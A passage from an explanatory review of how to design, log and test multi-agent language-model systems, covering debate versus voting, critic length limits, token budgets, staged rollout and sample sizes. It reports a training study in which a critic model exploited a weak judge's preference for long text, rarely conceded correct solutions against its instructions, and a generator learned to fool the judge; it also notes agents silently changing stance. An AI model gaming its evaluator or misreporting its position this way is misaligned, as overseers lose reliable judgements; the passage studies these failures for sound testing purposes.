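where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. Suppose five agents debate for three rounds, with a prompt of 600 tokens and answers of 200. Then r is 0.25 and k is 15 + 10 = 25. A fair baseline is a vote among 25 answers, although the debate has only five agents.

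Some comparisons that limit compute do favour groups of agents. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), voting reached 68.7% on MMLU-Pro, debate 70.0%, and a "mixture of agents" 71.4%, each using at most about 20 times the compute of a single answer. In a mixture of agents, several models answer and later layers of models combine those answers. Its advantage could come from using different models rather than from having models read each other's answers. Having the same mix of models vote would distinguish between these explanations.

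Voting fails badly when each agent has different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama-3.1-8B a choice of four candidates. All five agents saw the same four clues favouring the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six clues favouring the right one. A vote among 30 independent answers was right 1.0% of the time and a debate 18.2%, both worse than guessing. One agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. Anthropic found the same with much stronger models when it divided the facts between agents. A developer who can put all the facts in one prompt should therefore do that before trying to improve the discussion.

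Sometimes a developer can't or shouldn't use a single agent. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), using several agents is most defensible when they really differ, for instance in their permissions, owners or verifiable expertise. A company may want the agent that reads incoming email to have no access to payments, even if a single agent with access to both would solve more tasks.

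There is no good general rule for how many agents to use. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. But total token use kept rising as the groups grew, and lower use per agent doesn't mean better software. Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in groups of seven, while debates among agents using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro worked best with fewer agents.

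### Setting the rules of a discussion

A developer who wants the best of several proposals can request them separately and choose one without telling the agents they are competing. The evidence against elimination threats comes mainly from the Hunger Game Debate, though the elimination rule also did harm in MemeEconomy. Adding a fair judge is a riskier remedy, because it calmed the agents but halved their accuracy on search questions.

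If agents will discuss a question, each should first answer it without seeing the others' work, and the program should save those answers. This is mainly because agreement after a debate is a poor sign of accuracy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on 250 exam questions, five debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Debate was also no more accurate overall (56.7%) than a vote among 16 answers (about 58%), which used fewer tokens.

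The program can also skip the discussion if the saved answers match, since the groups studied by Pitre and colleagues were right far more often when they agreed at once. If the answers differ, the agents can look for evidence or debate for a round or two. Nobody seems to have tested this exact procedure.

Telling agents to resist pressure also has drawbacks. Agents that refuse to yield can prolong a dispute, as the rude debaters did, and they may reject corrections along with bad arguments. A fixed number of rounds limits the damage, provided the developer has decided what happens if the agents still disagree. The program could fall back on a vote among their first answers, or pass the question to a person if an error would be serious.

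Speaking order is harder to deal with because the first speaker had the advantage in some experiments and the last speaker had it in others. Choosing the order at random stops one agent from always benefiting, but it doesn't remove the bias from any single discussion. For an important decision, the program can run the discussion again in reverse order and treat a different result as a warning. If all the agents write at the same time, none of them speaks first, but the order in which their messages are listed may still matter.

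### Limiting critics to 150 words

The best evidence for a length limit comes from training rather than deployment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both as a generator, which solved a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts serve as the reward.) A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

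In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than a set limit, trying 50, 100 and 150 words, but left solutions unlimited. With these limits, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas training without a critic peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the generator learned to fool the judge.

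The word limits didn't make the critic fair. Its usual prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. With a 150-word limit, it also used more bold type and emphatic language. Kenton and colleagues warn that short critiques leave too little room to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation might help the judge.

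Deployed agents usually don't spend thousands of rounds learning what sways their judge, so they may exploit length less. But Zhao and colleagues found that even meaningless filler made an argument more persuasive to an untrained model. Limiting the length of criticism therefore seems sensible, though 150 words was simply the highest limit tested, on mathematics problems. The limit shouldn't apply to an agent's own working, because the arithmetic agents studied by Pilgrim and colleagues became much less accurate when they wrote less.

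### What should the program record?

The program should save the full text that an agent reads on each turn, including messages from peers and the contents of shared files. Someone who has only the message transcript can't tell whether an agent ignored a correction or never received it, and these two failures need different fixes.

The program should also ask each agent for its current answer in a fixed format after every round, because an agent's messages don't reliably show whether its answer has changed. Agents in simulated social networks shifted their stance without saying so, and Qian's debaters changed their tone but kept the same answers.

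On questions with known answers, these records show whether another round of discussion is worthwhile. Let a be the share of wrong answers that become right in a round, and b the share of right answers that become wrong. In a model that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes, an agent's average accuracy p changes to

p + (1 − p)a − pb

and the round lowers accuracy whenever p is greater than a / (a + b). Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.67. Agents that start at 75% accuracy will fall to 72.5%, while agents that start at 50% will rise to 55%. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many peers are right, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The developer also needs runs in which agents reconsider alone, like those of Bertalanič and Fortuna, to see how many of the changes come from peers.

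Limits on turns and tokens should cover the whole group, including any background programs it starts. One way to set them is to measure how much a single agent uses. In the customer-service experiments, the limit was four times what one agent used in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). The program warned the group when it was close to the limit and then allowed it only to talk to the customer.

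A token limit can itself cause failures. In the 13 combinations of model and task that passed the main checks, groups ran out of tokens in 15–68% of conversations. With Gemini 3 Flash on retail tasks, groups succeeded in 63% of the conversations they finished and 7% of those where they ran out of tokens. Developers should count these cases separately from wrong answers, and make sure a group that stops halfway doesn't leave an order half changed.

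### Testing in stages

Even agents that work well alone need testing as a group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance for organisations that control all the agents. The six kinds of failure it lists overlap largely with those in the experiments described earlier, including errors that spread from agent to agent, conformity, and similar models that fail on the same inputs.

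They recommend exposing the system to real consequences gradually and combining several kinds of evidence, including simulations, observational data, baseline comparisons and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail).

For example, a shop could first test its refund agents on simulated customers and a copy of its payment system. Next, the agents could read real requests and draft decisions for staff to compare with their own. The agents could then issue small refunds, at first with a person approving each one and later without approval. At every stage, the shop could plant a false instruction with one agent and check whether it spreads to the others, as Ash's "constitution" did.

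Reid and colleagues offer this as a toolkit, and no experiment has compared staged testing with a quicker release. They leave out agents owned by other organisations, so a shop whose agents negotiate with a supplier's agents needs further tests. Short stages will also miss slow failures, such as a program that keeps running for weeks.

### How many questions does a test need?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a competitive prompt lowers accuracy from 0.24 to 0.20, the difference that Ma and colleagues reported on search questions. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If each version of the prompt gets its own random set of questions, each set needs

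n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 is the value from the normal distribution for a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. With 0.24 and 0.20,

n = 7.85 × (0.1824 + 0.1600) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,680

or 3,360 questions altogether. Larger effects are much easier to find. A fall from 0.20 to 0.10, like the one with the fair judge, needs only about 200 questions per set.

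Using the same questions for both versions reduces the number, because some questions are easy or hard whatever the prompt. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to distinguish them. If D is the share of such questions and d is the difference in accuracy, the test needs approximately

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

questions, each answered under both prompts.

Results from Tran and Kiela give a realistic value for D. On 1,175 questions, a single agent was right and a chain of agents wrong on 124, while the chain was right and the single agent wrong on 72. D is therefore 196 / 1,175, or 0.167. At that value, detecting a four-point difference would take about 810 questions, less than half of 1,680. If D were 0.25, it would take about 1,220. A developer can estimate D from a pilot of about 200 questions before deciding how many to use in the full test.

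Pairing the answers by question also makes the analysis more sensitive. Tran and Kiela's two systems differed by 4.4 points, which is 2.3 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated, but (124 − 72) / √196, or 3.7, if they are paired.

To run the test, the developer would give the same group each question twice, once with each prompt, and keep the models, tools and token limits the same. The group's final answer should count as one result, because four agents in one debate influence each other and counting their answers separately would make the sample look larger than it is.

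A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the competitive prompt is harmless. With 810 questions and the same value of D, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, so even if the two measured scores were identical, the prompt could still lower the true score by nearly three points.
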